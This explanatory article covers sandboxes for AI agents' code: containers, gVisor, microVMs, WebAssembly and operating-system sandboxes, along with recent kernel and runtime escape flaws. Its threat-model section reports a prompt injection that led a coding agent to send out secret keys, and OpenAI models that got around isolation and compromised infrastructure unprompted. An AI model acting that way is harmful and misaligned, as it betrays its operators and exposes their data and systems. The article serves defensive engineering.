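# MicroVMs, containers, WebAssembly and operating-system sandboxes for running AI agents' code

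## What is an agent's code being isolated from?

An AI agent is a program that works on a task by letting a language model choose actions, carrying them out, and returning the results to the model so it can choose the next action. Many of these actions involve running a script the model wrote or installing a software package it named, usually faster than the person in charge could read any of the code. A *sandbox* is any arrangement that limits what a running program can reach, which limits the damage that unchecked code can do.

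Most sandboxes for agents use one of four technologies: containers, operating-system sandboxes, microVMs or WebAssembly. They differ mainly in what separates the agent's code from the machine. On an ordinary computer with no sandbox, the operating system's kernel separates the two, and each of the four technologies either reuses the kernel as the barrier or replaces it in that role.

### From a line of Python to the kernel and back

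The *kernel* is the core of an operating system and controls memory, files, devices and networks on behalf of programs. Harvard CS 61's *Kernel*, a set of course notes, defines it as the software that runs with full machine privilege. A *process* is a running program without that privilege. Both consist of ordinary machine instructions, so the processor distinguishes them by a number, the current *privilege level*. On x86-64 processors, the usual kind in servers, the level is 0 while the kernel runs and 3 while a process runs. At level 3 the processor will not execute instructions that operate a disk or change how memory is laid out. An attempt raises a fault, which transfers control to the kernel, and the kernel normally ends the process.

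The kernel also gives each process its own map from memory addresses to physical memory, which the processor applies at every access. A process therefore has no address for another process's memory, and trying to access the kernel's memory causes a fault. Otherwise the processor runs the process's instructions directly and at full speed, without the kernel checking each one.

A process on its own can thus compute, and do very little else. For anything further it makes a *system call*, a request to the kernel, for example to open a file or a network connection. Take this line, which reads a text file:

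```python
text = Path("clinic.rst").read_text()
```

The Python interpreter is itself a process. Inside it the line passes through several layers of library code, one that turns bytes into text, one that manages buffers and one that deals with raw files; *Reworking "Buffered I/O" in CPython*, a proposal by a developer of the standard interpreter, discusses them at length. At the bottom a handful of system calls remain. Maloney (2024), in *Reduce system calls in full-file FileIO.readall() case*, recorded them for a file of 343 bytes:

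| System call | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `openat` | open the file at this path for reading | the number 3 |
| `fstat` | the type and size of file 3 | an ordinary file, 343 bytes |
| `ioctl` | the terminal settings of file 3 | an error, because the file is not a terminal |
| `lseek` | the current position in file 3 | 0, the start |
| `read` | up to 344 bytes | 343 bytes |
| `read` | one more byte | nothing, the end of the file |
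| `close` | release the number 3 | success |

To make the first call, a library function puts the path and the number for `openat` in agreed places, such as the processor's registers, then executes a special instruction called a *trap*. As Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau (2019) explain in the textbook chapter *Mechanism: Limited Direct Execution*, the trap raises the privilege level and jumps into the kernel in a single step. The kernel registered the entry point when the machine started, so the process can pick a service by its number but can't choose the address it jumps to. If it could, it could jump past the permission check in the code that opens a file.

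The kernel, now running at level 0, must check the call's arguments because they came from an untrusted program. If a process passed `write` an address inside the kernel's memory and the kernel didn't check it, the process could read everything on the machine. For `openat`, fasterthanli.me's *Reading files the hard way* lists the steps that follow: the kernel checks whether the process may open the file, finds the file system responsible for the path, reserves a number and records which file it stands for. A second special instruction then returns the processor to level 3 and resumes the process just after its call. Python now has the file's number, 3, and uses it in the remaining calls.

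This happens constantly. Maloney's test program, a few lines of Python that read the 400-odd text files of Python's documentation, makes 4,734 system calls.

### Attack surface and escape

The Linux manual page *syscalls(2)* describes the system call as the "fundamental interface" between an application and the kernel. According to Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau, early versions of Unix had around twenty system calls, and most systems now have a few hundred. Any new release of Linux may add more. The kernel that handles these calls is one very large program. Lecture notes from MIT point out that a kernel of this kind has no internal isolation, so a bug in a device driver puts everything else in the kernel at risk.

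The *attack surface* of a sandbox is the code and interfaces outside it that code inside can influence. For an ordinary process, that means the system calls and all the kernel code they lead to. An *escape* happens when code inside a sandbox gains access that the boundary should have denied, either to the host (the machine that needs protection) or to another sandbox. The cause is usually a flaw in the attack surface or a mistake in configuring the boundary.

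*AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) divides the route out of a sandbox into four layers, from top to bottom: the agent's code, the kernel that answers its system calls, the program that runs the sandbox, and the host's kernel. All four are separate in a microVM, but in a container the second and fourth layers are the same kernel, which is the main reason to worry about containers.

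What counts as an escape depends on what the boundary protects. A sandbox should protect the host, including its files and other programs. A service that runs code for many customers on the same hardware must also protect each customer, or *tenant*, from the others. The boundary may also need to protect data inside the sandbox, such as a company's source code, and outside parties whose computers the agent might attack over the network. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026), a sandbox for coding agents on Apple computers, separates a "south" boundary towards the host from a "north" boundary towards the network. Strengthening one does not strengthen the other. For example, code that never leaves its virtual machine can still upload every file the user put there. (A later section covers files, networks and credentials as routes of harm.) Andronchik and Lokhmakov assume a single operator running untrusted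 code on its own machines and do not study attacks between tenants, so their measurements support no conclusion about a shared cloud service.

### Four sources of danger

The most ordinary danger is an honest mistake. An agent may delete the wrong directory or overwrite a configuration file it misunderstood. Language models also invent plausible package names. An attacker can publish malware under such a name, and Prasakis counts installing it among the known risks of coding agents.

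In a *prompt injection*, an attacker plants instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page, a document or a comment in a program. The model receives its user's instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, with no reliable marker between them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (Christodorescu, Fernandes, Hooda and colleagues, 2026) analyses a real case in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Instructions hidden in a code file led the agent to read secret keys and send them to an outsider's server. The weakness was that the commands Claude Code ran without asking for approval included one that could send data out.

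A malicious package or user can do harm even when the model isn't confused. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) warns that agent software draws on many third-party libraries, often with little screening, and that one hijacked package account can spread a hidden back door to hundreds of thousands of agents. On a hosted service, the customer may be the attacker and may have rented the sandbox specifically to break out of it.

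Finally, a capable model may try to escape its isolation without being told to. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI models in internal cybersecurity tests in July 2026 got around the controls that isolated them from the internet. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were running with reduced safeguards, but no human had directed them to do this.

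A designer can treat these very different events alike because neither the kernel nor a sandbox has access to the motive behind a system call. A request to open a password file carries the same call number and path whether it comes from a confused agent, a deceived one, a poisoned package or a model trying to obtain the passwords. Prasakis therefore calls the reason an agent turns hostile immaterial, and assumes an adversary with full control of everything inside the sandbox. Operating systems have long worked this way. A kernel ends a process that accesses forbidden memory, whether the cause is a bug or an attack.

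Christodorescu and colleagues use the same comparison to argue that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component, much as a kernel treats a process, and enforce security outside it. The host's operating system, the sandbox, the policy and whatever checks each request against the policy must then work correctly. Together they form the *trusted computing base*, which must withstand deliberate attack by the model and should be as small as possible. They argue against relying on better-behaved models largely because attackers kept getting past the defences built into image classifiers, and later those built into language models. They describe it as a conjecture that this will always be so for prompt injection. Their position does not depend on that conjecture, since a well-behaved model still leaves less for the other defences to stop.

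Mistakes and attacks don't require equally strong boundaries. A permission check stops a mistaken deletion, but an attacker blocked by the same check can go on to search the kernel for a bug. A boundary built for the attacker will also contain the mistake, but it may be slower or fail to run some of the software the agent needs. A developer worried mainly about mistakes could reasonably choose a weaker one. Prasakis, who chose a microVM, declines to rank it against Seatbelt, the sandbox in Apple's kernel, saying that the comparison depends on the threat model.

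### The shapes of agent work

How much delay or incompatibility is acceptable in a sandbox depends on the work. In the simplest case, a chatbot writes a dozen lines of Python to add up a spreadsheet or draw a chart, runs them once and discards the environment. The sandbox should start quickly because the user is waiting for the answer, and it should include the usual numerical libraries.

A coding session is longer and messier. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey, describes command-line tools such as Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI, which let a developer hand over a whole task from the terminal. Such an agent works through a shell, the program that accepts typed commands, and may spend hours editing a project, installing packages, running tests and starting local web servers. It needs the developer's actual files and most of the developer's tools.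 It typically runs on the developer's own machine, and Prasakis's small informal survey suggests that in most cases it has no separate sandbox. Startup time hardly matters in a session this long, but a missing compiler does.

Other agents run on servers as parts of larger programs, with little or no human attention. Much of what they execute is small tool calls, such as a function that converts a date or filters a table. Each call may take only a few milliseconds and need no shell, packages or network. If the sandbox took a second to start, the agent would spend far longer waiting for it than running the call.

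Training uses the most sandboxes. In reinforcement learning, a model repeatedly attempts programming tasks, a program such as a test suite scores each attempt, and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. Thousands of attempts may run at once, each in its own sandbox. OpenAI describes the sandboxes it uses for training and evaluation as isolated virtual computers in the cloud, with internet access switched off for some tasks, and in most settings it intends the agents to have no contact with one another. At this scale, the memory each sandbox uses matters a great deal. Isolation between sandboxes also matters, even though they all belong to the same company, because an agent that can read another's notes can copy its answers.

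### Three places for the boundary

Prasakis sorts sandboxes by whether the boundary lies in a kernel shared with the host, in a separate kernel, or in a language runtime, the software that runs programs written in a particular language or format.

With a shared kernel, the host's kernel handles the seven system calls and enforces the limits. A *container* is a group of ordinary processes with a restricted view of that kernel, so that `openat` finds only the container's files. An *operating-system sandbox* is a policy that the kernel enforces on one program and its children, using tools such as Landlock and bubblewrap on Linux or Seatbelt on macOS. *gVisor* fits the scheme less neatly because it is a kernel written as an ordinary program, and it handles a container's system calls itself so that few reach the host's kernel. Andronchik and Lokhmakov put it in a separate class, and one of their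 tests shows why. When they ran a command that prints the kernel's version inside five sandbox products, the container-based one returned the host's version, the three microVM products returned versions of their own, and gVisor returned "4.19.0-gvisor", which is not the version of any Linux kernel on the machine.

A *microVM* is a virtual machine with its own kernel and very few emulated devices, built to start quickly. The seven calls go to this guest kernel rather than the host's. Code that takes over the guest kernel completely is still inside the virtual machine, and must get past the host program that runs the virtual machine to escape.

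*WebAssembly* puts the boundary in a runtime. It is a portable instruction format whose programs can touch only their own memory and the functions handed to them. The format has no instruction for a system call, so a program can read a file only if it is given a function that does so. The MIT notes mention an older, related idea, an operating system that relies on a strongly typed programming language instead of privilege levels. According to the notes, its users can run only what approved languages and compilers produce. WebAssembly has a similar limitation, since somebody has to compile the Python interpreter to WebAssembly before the line of Python can run there.

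## How do containers work, and what does gVisor change?

A *container runtime* makes a Linux container by starting an ordinary process and having the kernel place several separate restrictions on it. The usual runtime is runc. According to CNCF's *runc container breakout vulnerabilities a technical overview* (2025), runc is the default for Docker and Podman, two tools for building and starting containers, and for Kubernetes, which manages containers across many machines.

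### From a process to a container

A container starts from an *image*, an archive of all the files its program needs. For the Python example, these are the interpreter, its libraries and the text files it will read. Docker unpacks the image into a directory, and runc then creates a process with its own *namespaces*, which are private versions of things that processes normally share. A mount namespace gives the process a separate tree of files, and runc puts the unpacked image at the top of that tree, so `/etc/passwd` leads to the image's file and no path leads to the host's. A process namespace hides the other programs on the machine, and a network namespace supplies separate interfaces and addresses. Docker's documentation lists the kernel's store of keys and the system clock among the things that have no namespace, so a container that could set the clock would set it for the whole machine.

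Namespaces control what a process can see, but not how much it can use. *Control groups*, or cgroups, limit processor time, memory and the number of processes, so a runaway loop in an agent's script cannot exhaust the host. They can also restrict access to devices. Andronchik and Lokhmakov tried to open 25 device files in one container product, and the cgroup's rules blocked 21.

Unix traditionally let the user named root do everything. Linux divides this power into about forty *capabilities*, such as `CAP_SYS_TIME` for setting the clock and `CAP_SYS_BOOT` for restarting the machine. Docker withholds most of them, so root inside a container can install packages but can't restart the host.

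An optional *user namespace* also renumbers users. A process can be user 0, root, inside the container, while the kernel treats it as an unprivileged user, such as user 100000, when it accesses anything outside. This reduces what the contained code can do if the operator sets up the namespace. But code that creates its own user namespace can reach parts of the kernel that ordinary users normally can't, and exploiting several past kernel flaws depended on that access. Docker's defaults therefore block the calls that create new namespaces.

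The last restriction is a *seccomp* filter, a short program that the kernel runs at the start of every system call. The filter can read the call's number and the raw values of its arguments, and it can let the call proceed or return an error. If an argument is a memory address, the filter can't read what is stored there, so it can block `openat` entirely but not for a particular path. Docker's default filter is a list of permitted calls that leaves out around 44 of more than 300. The omitted calls include those for loading code into the kernel, mounting file systems and restarting the machine, and many of them also need a capability that the container lacks. Docker also blocks io_uring, an interface for fast reading and writing, because its vulnerabilities had made it possible to escape from containers. Letting most programs run unchanged limits how strict the filter can be, and Docker's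 documentation describes it as "moderately protective".

### Who answers when a container reads a file?

Suppose the line of Python that reads `clinic.rst` runs in a container. It makes the same seven system calls as before. The trap for `openat` enters the host's kernel, because the machine has no other kernel. The seccomp filter allows the call. The kernel then looks up the path from the root of the container's file tree, checks the file's permissions against the process's user ID, and returns file descriptor 3.

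When the `read` call follows, the kernel copies 343 bytes out of its *page cache*, where it keeps the contents of recently used files in memory, and charges that memory to the container's cgroup. The restrictions affect which file the path leads to and how much memory the process may use, but the file is opened and read by the same kernel code that serves the host's own programs. Whittaker (2026) points out in *Ubuntu Container Escape Vulnerability Gets Public Exploit Before Kernel Patch Arrives* that namespaces, cgroups and seccomp all rely on the kernel, so an attacker who can exploit it from inside a container may get past all of them at once.

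### Escapes through the kernel

Code can escape a container through a flaw in the kernel, a flaw in the runtime or a careless setting. The major cases of 2026 came from kernel flaws.

Copy Fail, a Linux kernel vulnerability catalogued as CVE-2026-31431, became public on 29 April. CERT/CC's *Linux kernel contains local privilege escalation vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026) traces it to a logic error in the interface through which programs use the kernel's cryptographic functions. An unprivileged user could become root by changing the page cache's copy of a file they could read, four bytes at a time. The attack worked reliably, didn't depend on timing, and left the file on disk unchanged, so checks of the disk found nothing. The whole machine shares one page cache, so the damage could spread beyond one container. Kernel developers fixed the flaw by undoing the change that had made the cryptographic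 code work on data in place. Docker also changed its default filter to block the interface.

That second remedy was not available for CVE-2026-80521, a flaw in the kernel's handling of Unix sockets, which programs on the same machine use to talk to each other. The Hacker News' *Exploit Released for Unpatched Ubuntu Linux Flaw Enabling Host-Root Container Escape* (2026) describes it as a use-after-free, meaning that under certain timing the kernel kept using memory after releasing it. A process in a container could exploit this to become root on the host. The standard Docker and Kubernetes filters allow Unix sockets because many programs need them, so the attack used only permitted calls.

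DepthFirst, the security company that found the flaw, used a working exploit to win a place in a Google competition on 24 July, before the fix existed. The fix entered the main kernel on 6 August, and DepthFirst published its exploit on 22 September. A day later, Ubuntu had not shipped the fix for any affected version. No workaround existed, and no one had confirmed an attack outside the laboratory.

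Two more kernel flaws that let code escape from containers came to light between these. *Chyba GhostLock umožňuje uniknout z kontejneru a získat roota* (Krčmář) reports one that Nebula Security found, and *18 лет в ядре Linux* (Antipov, 2026) reports another that had been in the kernel since version 2.6.25.

| Flaw | Part of the kernel | Entered the kernel | Became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431) | cryptographic interface | 2017 | April 2026 |
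| GhostLock (CVE-2026-43499) | futexes, which let threads wait for one another | about 2011 | July 2026 |
| SCTPhantom (CVE-2026-64564) | SCTP, a network protocol | 2008 | August 2026 |
| CVE-2026-80521 | Unix sockets | 2024 | fix in August, exploit in September 2026 |

AI tools helped to find at least three of the four flaws. Theori, which found Copy Fail, used one to analyse the kernel's source code, and DepthFirst credits its own model and a test system that people operated. A researcher at OpenAI reported the Unix socket flaw independently. DepthFirst argues that AI has made such flaws so much easier to find that organisations should stop treating containers as a security boundary. It has an interest in saying so, because it builds models that find them. Still, three of the flaws had gone unfixed for nine to eighteen years, and all four came to light within five months.

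### Escapes through the runtime

A bug-free kernel would not protect the host if the runtime set up the container incorrectly. While setting up a container, runc runs with high privileges and handles files from somebody else's image. On 5 November 2025, *runc container breakouts via procfs writes* (Sarai, 2025) disclosed three related flaws in this stage: CVE-2025-31133, CVE-2025-52565 and CVE-2025-52881. All three were logic errors. When mounting certain files or writing certain settings, runc did not check thoroughly enough that a path still led to the intended place.

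The files at risk were in `/proc`, a directory through which Linux exposes kernel information and settings. Some of those settings apply to the whole machine, so a container that could write to them could crash the host or take it over. The third flaw could also prevent runc from applying the rules of AppArmor or SELinux, Linux access-control systems that might otherwise have blocked attacks using the first two. The first and third flaws affected every known version of runc.

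The maintainers fixed the flaws with more than twenty patches, which they released together in versions 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3 because the fixes overlapped. Two other runtimes, youki and crun, appeared to have similar flaws. The developers of LXC, another runtime, do not count such escapes as security bugs because they consider any container without a user namespace insecure.

An attacker needed control over how the container's files were mounted, usually through a malicious image or Dockerfile (the instructions Docker follows to build an image). Operators were therefore exposed if they let a coding agent write and build its own Dockerfiles, a normal part of software work, but not if they only ran the agent's scripts in one fixed, trusted image.

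A similar but smaller runc flaw followed in June 2026. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-41579* (2026), a malicious image could make runc delete files with one particular name on the host, or create a fixed set of links there. Docker's way of preparing images happened to block the attack.

### Careless settings

An operator can also undo the restrictions without any bug. The best-known way is to give a container access to the Docker socket, the file through which programs send commands to Docker's background service. Operators often do this so that an agent can build images. But the service normally runs as root and will start a container with whatever access the request specifies, including access to all the host's files, so sharing the socket in effect gives the agent root on the host.

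Kubernetes has similar pitfalls. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, Podala Narasimha (2026) names privileged containers, shared host namespaces and mounted host directories as the most direct routes from a compromised container to the host. According to the Kubernetes 1.34 documentation, containers run without a seccomp filter unless the administrator requests the runtime's default. The container product that Andronchik and Lokhmakov examined also had no filter, so operators can't assume that every container has the protection of Docker's filter.

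### How much does hardening help?

For running agents' code, Podala Narasimha recommends a configuration that removes nearly everything a script can do without. In Docker, similar settings look like this:

```
docker run --rm --user 1000 --cap-drop ALL \
  --security-opt no-new-privileges --read-only \
  --cpus 1 --memory 1g --pids-limit 200 --network none \
  sandbox-image python count.py
```

The script runs as an unprivileged user with no capabilities and no way to gain any. It can't change the image's files, use more than one processor or one gigabyte of memory, or reach the network. Docker's default seccomp filter also applies.

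Settings like these would have stopped much of what went wrong. Sarai's advisory says that a user namespace blocks two of the three runc attacks, and so does running as a non-root user, because ordinary file permissions then protect `/proc`. For the third, it recommends rootless containers, in which runc itself has no special privileges. CNCF adds that the risk is much lower for anyone who uses a controlled set of vetted images. There is some evidence that these settings can also help against a kernel flaw. An operator of the machines that build the GNOME desktop ran Copy Fail inside a rootless Podman container, and dragonsreach.it's *CVE-2026-31431* (2026) records that the kernel blocked the attempt to gain root. A hardened container also starts quickly, works on any Linux machine and runs ordinary software, so it is a reasonable choice against an agent's honest mistakes.

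Hostile code, however, needs only one flaw in the part of the kernel that the container is still allowed to use. Podala Narasimha makes this argument in the same paper and therefore runs the hardened configuration under gVisor. CVE-2026-80521 supports the argument, because the exploit needed neither root nor a blocked call. To stop it, a tighter filter would have had to forbid Unix sockets. Whittaker notes in mitigation that an attacker must first be able to run code on the machine, but an agent's sandbox always meets that condition because it exists to run such code.

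A filter could in theory be much stricter if it allowed only the calls one program needs. But a filter meant for most programs has to leave most of the kernel exposed, according to gVisor's introduction for security researchers. An agent may run a compiler one minute and a database the next, so nobody can list its calls in advance. Installing updates promptly helps only after someone has reported the flaw and the distributor has shipped the fix, and in this case Ubuntu's users were still waiting after 48 days. The GNOME operator, whose rootless containers had held, had earlier cited Copy Fail as a reason to give each job its own virtual machine.

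### gVisor puts a second kernel in front

gVisor keeps the packaging of containers and changes which kernel answers their system calls. Google released it as open source in 2018, and in October 2026 the gVisor blog announced that the project was moving to CNCF, the foundation that also looks after Kubernetes. It takes the form of a runtime, `runsc`, that Docker and Kubernetes can use in place of runc. Once an administrator has installed it, adding `--runtime=runsc` to the command above runs the same image under gVisor.

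gVisor's main component is the *Sentry*, a program that acts as the kernel for the processes in the sandbox. The Sentry runs on the host as an ordinary process with few privileges. It has its own memory management, file systems, network stack and process table, all written from scratch in Go, a programming language that prevents most of the memory errors behind flaws like CVE-2026-80521. When a program in the sandbox requests its own process number, the Sentry looks it up in its table and returns it without calling the host's kernel. When one program waits for data from another through a pipe, the Sentry may make a system call to the host in order to wait, but it is not the same call the program made.

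The Sentry never forwards a program's system calls to the host. Programs therefore can't use kernel features that the Sentry lacks, and programs that make many system calls run more slowly.

gVisor must catch each system call before the host's kernel carries it out, and it can do so in two ways. The default, *Systrap*, uses seccomp. The trap instruction still takes the processor into the host's kernel, but a seccomp rule there stops the call and makes the kernel send the process a signal. A small piece of gVisor code handles the signal and passes the request to the Sentry. Systrap needs no special processor features, so gVisor can run inside a rented virtual machine.

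The alternative to Systrap uses KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines. The sandboxed program runs like an unprivileged program in a virtual machine, and the Sentry receives its system calls in place of a guest kernel. KVM performs well directly on a physical machine but is generally slower than Systrap inside a virtual one. With either method, the host's interception mechanism remains exposed to the sandbox, so a flaw in seccomp or KVM could weaken the isolation.

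### The same call under gVisor

When Python calls `openat` in a gVisor sandbox, the Sentry receives the request and looks up the path in its own file system. If the file belongs to the sandbox's internal state, such as an entry in `/proc`, the Sentry handles everything itself. `clinic.rst` is stored on the host's disk, and in gVisor's basic design the Sentry can't open it. As gVisor's overview explains, it has to ask the *Gofer*, a separate process that looks after the container's files. The Gofer opens the file through the host's kernel and hands the open file back over a socket. The Sentry enters it in its own table as number 3 and resumes Python. (In an optional mode, directfs, the Sentry may open files itself.)

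The Sentry returns the usual error for `ioctl` and handles `lseek` using its own record of the file position. For `read`, it makes a separate read request to the host, with arguments it sets itself, and copies the 343 bytes into Python's memory.

The host's kernel has still opened and read a file, but Python did not compose the requests. Kernel exploits usually depend on unusual arguments, rare combinations of calls or precise timing, and a program behind the Sentry has much less control over these. gVisor's *Security Model* compares this with a virtual machine, where a guest's read from its disk also ends in a host call that the guest does not compose.

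A seccomp filter on the Sentry limits the damage if an attacker takes it over. In 2018 the filter allowed 55 host calls, which did not include `open` or `socket`, according to the technical notes *Gvisor inside* (2018). By May 2026 Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted 84. In their tests the Sentry used 33 of these to run a trivial command and 41 to run a Python script with numerical libraries. By contrast, a container with Docker's default filter may make more than 250 different calls and can choose all their arguments. The Sentry also has an empty mount namespace and few capabilities. An attacker would normally have to exploit one flaw in the Sentry and another in the host's kernel, and the two share no code.

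An older kernel flaw shows how this is supposed to work. gVisor's *Containing a Real Vulnerability* (2020) describes an exploit that used the loopback interface, through which a computer sends network traffic to itself. In a gVisor sandbox, the loopback interface is part of the Sentry, so the exploit's traffic never reached the host's network code. Google Cloud told customers of its gVisor-based services that they were protected and had nothing to patch. Both accounts come from people who built or sold the product, but anyone can check the argument against the design. The same argument should apply to CVE-2026-80521, because Unix sockets between sandboxed programs exist only inside the Sentry.

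### What gVisor takes for granted

gVisor depends on the host's kernel to handle the remaining calls correctly, and on the kernel's cgroups to stop a sandbox from using up the machine's resources. It offers little protection against *side channels*, in which a program infers secrets from the timing or other physical effects of the processor's work. Sandboxed code runs directly on the processor, as it does in a container or a virtual machine, so that protection has to come from the host's kernel and the hardware. gVisor also can't help if a flaw in the software above it causes a container to start without it. If an operator mounts a directory of secrets into the sandbox, code inside can read them just as it could read `clinic.rst`.

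The *Security Model* says that gVisor and virtual machines both greatly reduce the attack surface, and that using virtualization hardware doesn't by itself settle which is safer. gVisor's developers don't claim that it is safer than a virtual machine. gVisor emulates no hardware devices, which removes one source of flaws in virtual machines, but the Sentry has to imitate a very large and complicated interface. The developers try to keep that imitation safe by restricting code that bypasses Go's memory checks to a few marked parts, kept in separate marked files, and by continuously *fuzzing* the Sentry, which means feeding it large numbers of unexpected inputs to look for crashes.

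gVisor's published vulnerability record is short. releasealert.dev's *google/gvisor CVE History* lists four flaws from 2018 to 2025. The most serious for a sandbox let an attacker rename files on the host, through a call that the seccomp filter permitted until August 2018. Another flaw from that year let attackers overwrite memory in processes running as root, but only within the sandbox. A later bug let an attacker with root privileges inside the sandbox crash it, and one from 2025 gave unprivileged users access to restricted files because `runsc` briefly ran with permissions close to root's. vuln.today describes a fifth flaw, a weak hashing method that let a remote attacker work out a local network address and an identifier useful for tracking the machine. None of the five flaws, as described, allows a full takeover of the host from inside a sandbox.

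This total is not directly comparable with the Linux kernel's. gVisor's *SECURITY.md* states that the project generally assigns CVE numbers only to flaws that cross the sandbox boundary, so an unknown number of bugs inside the Sentry never appear in CVE lists. An attacker could use one of these bugs as the first step of an escape.

Several AI companies nevertheless rely on gVisor to run agents' code. The project's list of users, which carries a disclaimer that it is not an endorsement, includes Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic uses gVisor to contain code execution in claude.ai, and OpenAI uses it for "some higher-risk tasks". The cloud provider Modal and the data company Snowflake run their customers' code in it. Tencent starts millions of gVisor sandboxes a day to train agents by reinforcement learning. Its engineers wrote on the gVisor blog (2026) that they wanted a sandbox that tightly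 limited access to the kernel but was light and easy to deploy in large numbers.

Not all of these users consider gVisor sufficient on its own. Modal now offers virtual machines alongside its gVisor sandboxes (*run untrusted code safely*). In *Sandboxing and AI*, the security engineer akingscote (2026) argues that no single sandbox is enough for testing models with strong hacking skills, and prefers to run gVisor inside a Kubernetes cluster that monitors system calls and network traffic for early signs of an attack.

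## How do operating-system sandboxes confine a coding agent?

An operating-system sandbox runs the agent's commands as ordinary processes on the host, and the kernel returns an error when a process tries something the sandbox's policy forbids, such as writing outside one folder. The developer's files, compilers and settings stay where they are, whereas a container has none of them until somebody adds them.

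Prasakis lists Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Gemini and Grok Build among the agents that come with an operating-system sandbox. These sandboxes depend on features of the operating system, which differ between Linux, macOS and Windows.

### Landlock

Linux has included Landlock since version 5.13. A program uses it to give up some of its own access in three steps (Salaün, *Landlock*, 2026). It first creates a ruleset that names the kinds of action to deny by default, such as writing files or opening TCP connections. It then adds exceptions, such as reading and running anything under `/usr`. Finally, it applies the ruleset to itself with another system call.

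None of this requires administrator rights. An unprivileged program only has to give up the ability to gain privileges later by running programs such as `sudo`. Every process it starts afterwards inherits the restrictions, and none can remove them. A child process can add its own rulesets, up to a total of 16, and an action is then allowed only if every ruleset permits it.

When Python calls `openat` on `clinic.rst` under Landlock, the host's kernel makes its usual checks and then looks for a rule that allows reading the file or a folder above it. If there is no such rule, Python gets an error. The kernel checks when Python opens the file, not at each `read`, so files that were already open stay readable.

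Landlock at first covered only files. Later versions added other restrictions:

| Landlock version | What it can newly restrict |
|---|---|
| 1 | reading, writing, running, creating and deleting files |
| 3 | cutting files short |
| 4 | TCP connections, by port |
| 6 | signals to other processes, and Unix sockets without a file path |
| 9 | Unix sockets with a file path |
| 10 | UDP traffic, by port |
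| 12 | capabilities and new namespaces |

Salaün advises programs to apply whatever the running kernel supports, so the same agent may be less confined on an older machine. Before version 3 of Landlock, for instance, code that could not write to a file could still empty it. Even now, Landlock can't stop a program from changing a file's permissions or owner if Linux's ordinary rules allow it. Its network rules apply to port numbers, so it can allow web traffic in general but can't limit that traffic to one site.

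### bubblewrap

bubblewrap is a small Linux program, `bwrap`, that builds a sandbox from the same namespaces that containers use, but without an image. According to Arch Linux's *BWRAP(1)*, it starts with an empty file tree in memory, to which the caller adds folders from the host. This command, for example, runs a project's tests:

```
bwrap --ro-bind / / --dev /dev --proc /proc \
  --bind ~/project ~/project \
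  --unshare-pid --unshare-net npm test
```

The first option makes the whole disk visible but read-only, and the second line makes the project folder writable. The last line runs the command in namespaces that hide the host's other processes and give it a network with no outside connection. All processes that `npm test` starts stay in these namespaces.

Debian's copy of the bubblewrap project's notes describes bubblewrap as a tool for constructing sandboxes, with no security policy of its own. If the caller forgets `--unshare-net`, the sandboxed program can still use the network. But bubblewrap always disables `sudo` and similar programs, which run as root no matter who starts them.

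An ordinary user can run `bwrap` only if the kernel lets ordinary users create user namespaces. Debian allows this by default, though it acknowledges that forbidding it makes some kernel attacks harder. Ubuntu has restricted it since version 24.04, so an administrator has to make an exception once. Anthropic's instructions exempt only `bwrap`. OpenAI's *Sandbox* suggests a command that lifts the restriction for every program on the machine, which is worse because it removes that protection altogether.

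### Seatbelt

Seatbelt is part of the macOS kernel. A caller writes a profile of allowed and forbidden operations, and the command `sandbox-exec` starts a program under that profile. Child processes inherit it. Profiles can restrict network connections, messages to other applications, and which paths a program can read or write. The user needs neither administrator rights nor extra software.

Seatbelt checks a path each time a program tries to access it, so its rules also apply to files created after the program started. Anthropic publishes a sandbox runtime that wraps a whole process in Seatbelt on macOS or bubblewrap on Linux. If the agent downloads a repository halfway through a session, the runtime on macOS protects the repository's git hooks, which are scripts that git runs automatically. On Linux, the runtime does not protect those hooks because it builds its list of forbidden paths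 only once, at launch.

Apple has deprecated `sandbox-exec` and directs developers to App Sandbox, which suits packaged applications that declare the permissions they need in advance. The command still works, and Codex uses it, but Apple could remove it.

### Windows

In September 2025, users of OpenAI's Codex on Windows had to approve nearly every command or let all of them run freely. In *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, Wiesen explains that when OpenAI began work on a sandbox, he considered three existing Windows mechanisms and rejected them all because none suited a coding agent. AppContainer suits applications whose exact access needs are known in advance. Windows Sandbox is a disposable virtual machine that has no access to the user's own files and tools, and it is not available on Windows Home. Integrity levels would have let every low-trust program on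 the computer write to the project folder.

His first prototype needed no administrator rights. It ran each command under two identities, the user's and an invented one, and Windows allowed a write only if both had permission. To block network access, the prototype set environment variables that pointed programs to a dead address, but any program that ignored the variables could still connect.

The current version creates two extra Windows users and has the firewall block all outgoing traffic from one of them. Codex runs each command as one or the other, depending on whether the command may use the network. Setup requires an administrator's approval to create the users and the firewall rules.

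Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) announced a preview of a shared alternative, Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), in June. MXC can confine a single process, which is how GitHub's Copilot CLI now runs code that its model generates. It can also run an agent in a separate session under its own user account, away from the user's desktop and clipboard. According to Microsoft's notes for developers, MXC on Windows can't yet block access to a particular file path or filter network traffic by host.

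### What Claude Code and Codex allow by default

The two best-documented agents have different sandbox defaults. The table shows Anthropic's as of October 2026, which apply once the user turns the sandbox on, and OpenAI's as of mid-2026.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox on at first start | no | yes |
| Commands can write to | the project and a temporary folder | the project and temporary folders |
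| Exceptions inside the project | settings files, git hooks and git configuration | all of `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` |
| Commands can read | almost the whole computer | almost the whole computer |
| Network | through a proxy, which asks about each new host | off |
| Linux | bubblewrap | bubblewrap and seccomp |
| Windows | only inside WSL2, Microsoft's Linux environment | OpenAI's own sandbox, or WSL2 |

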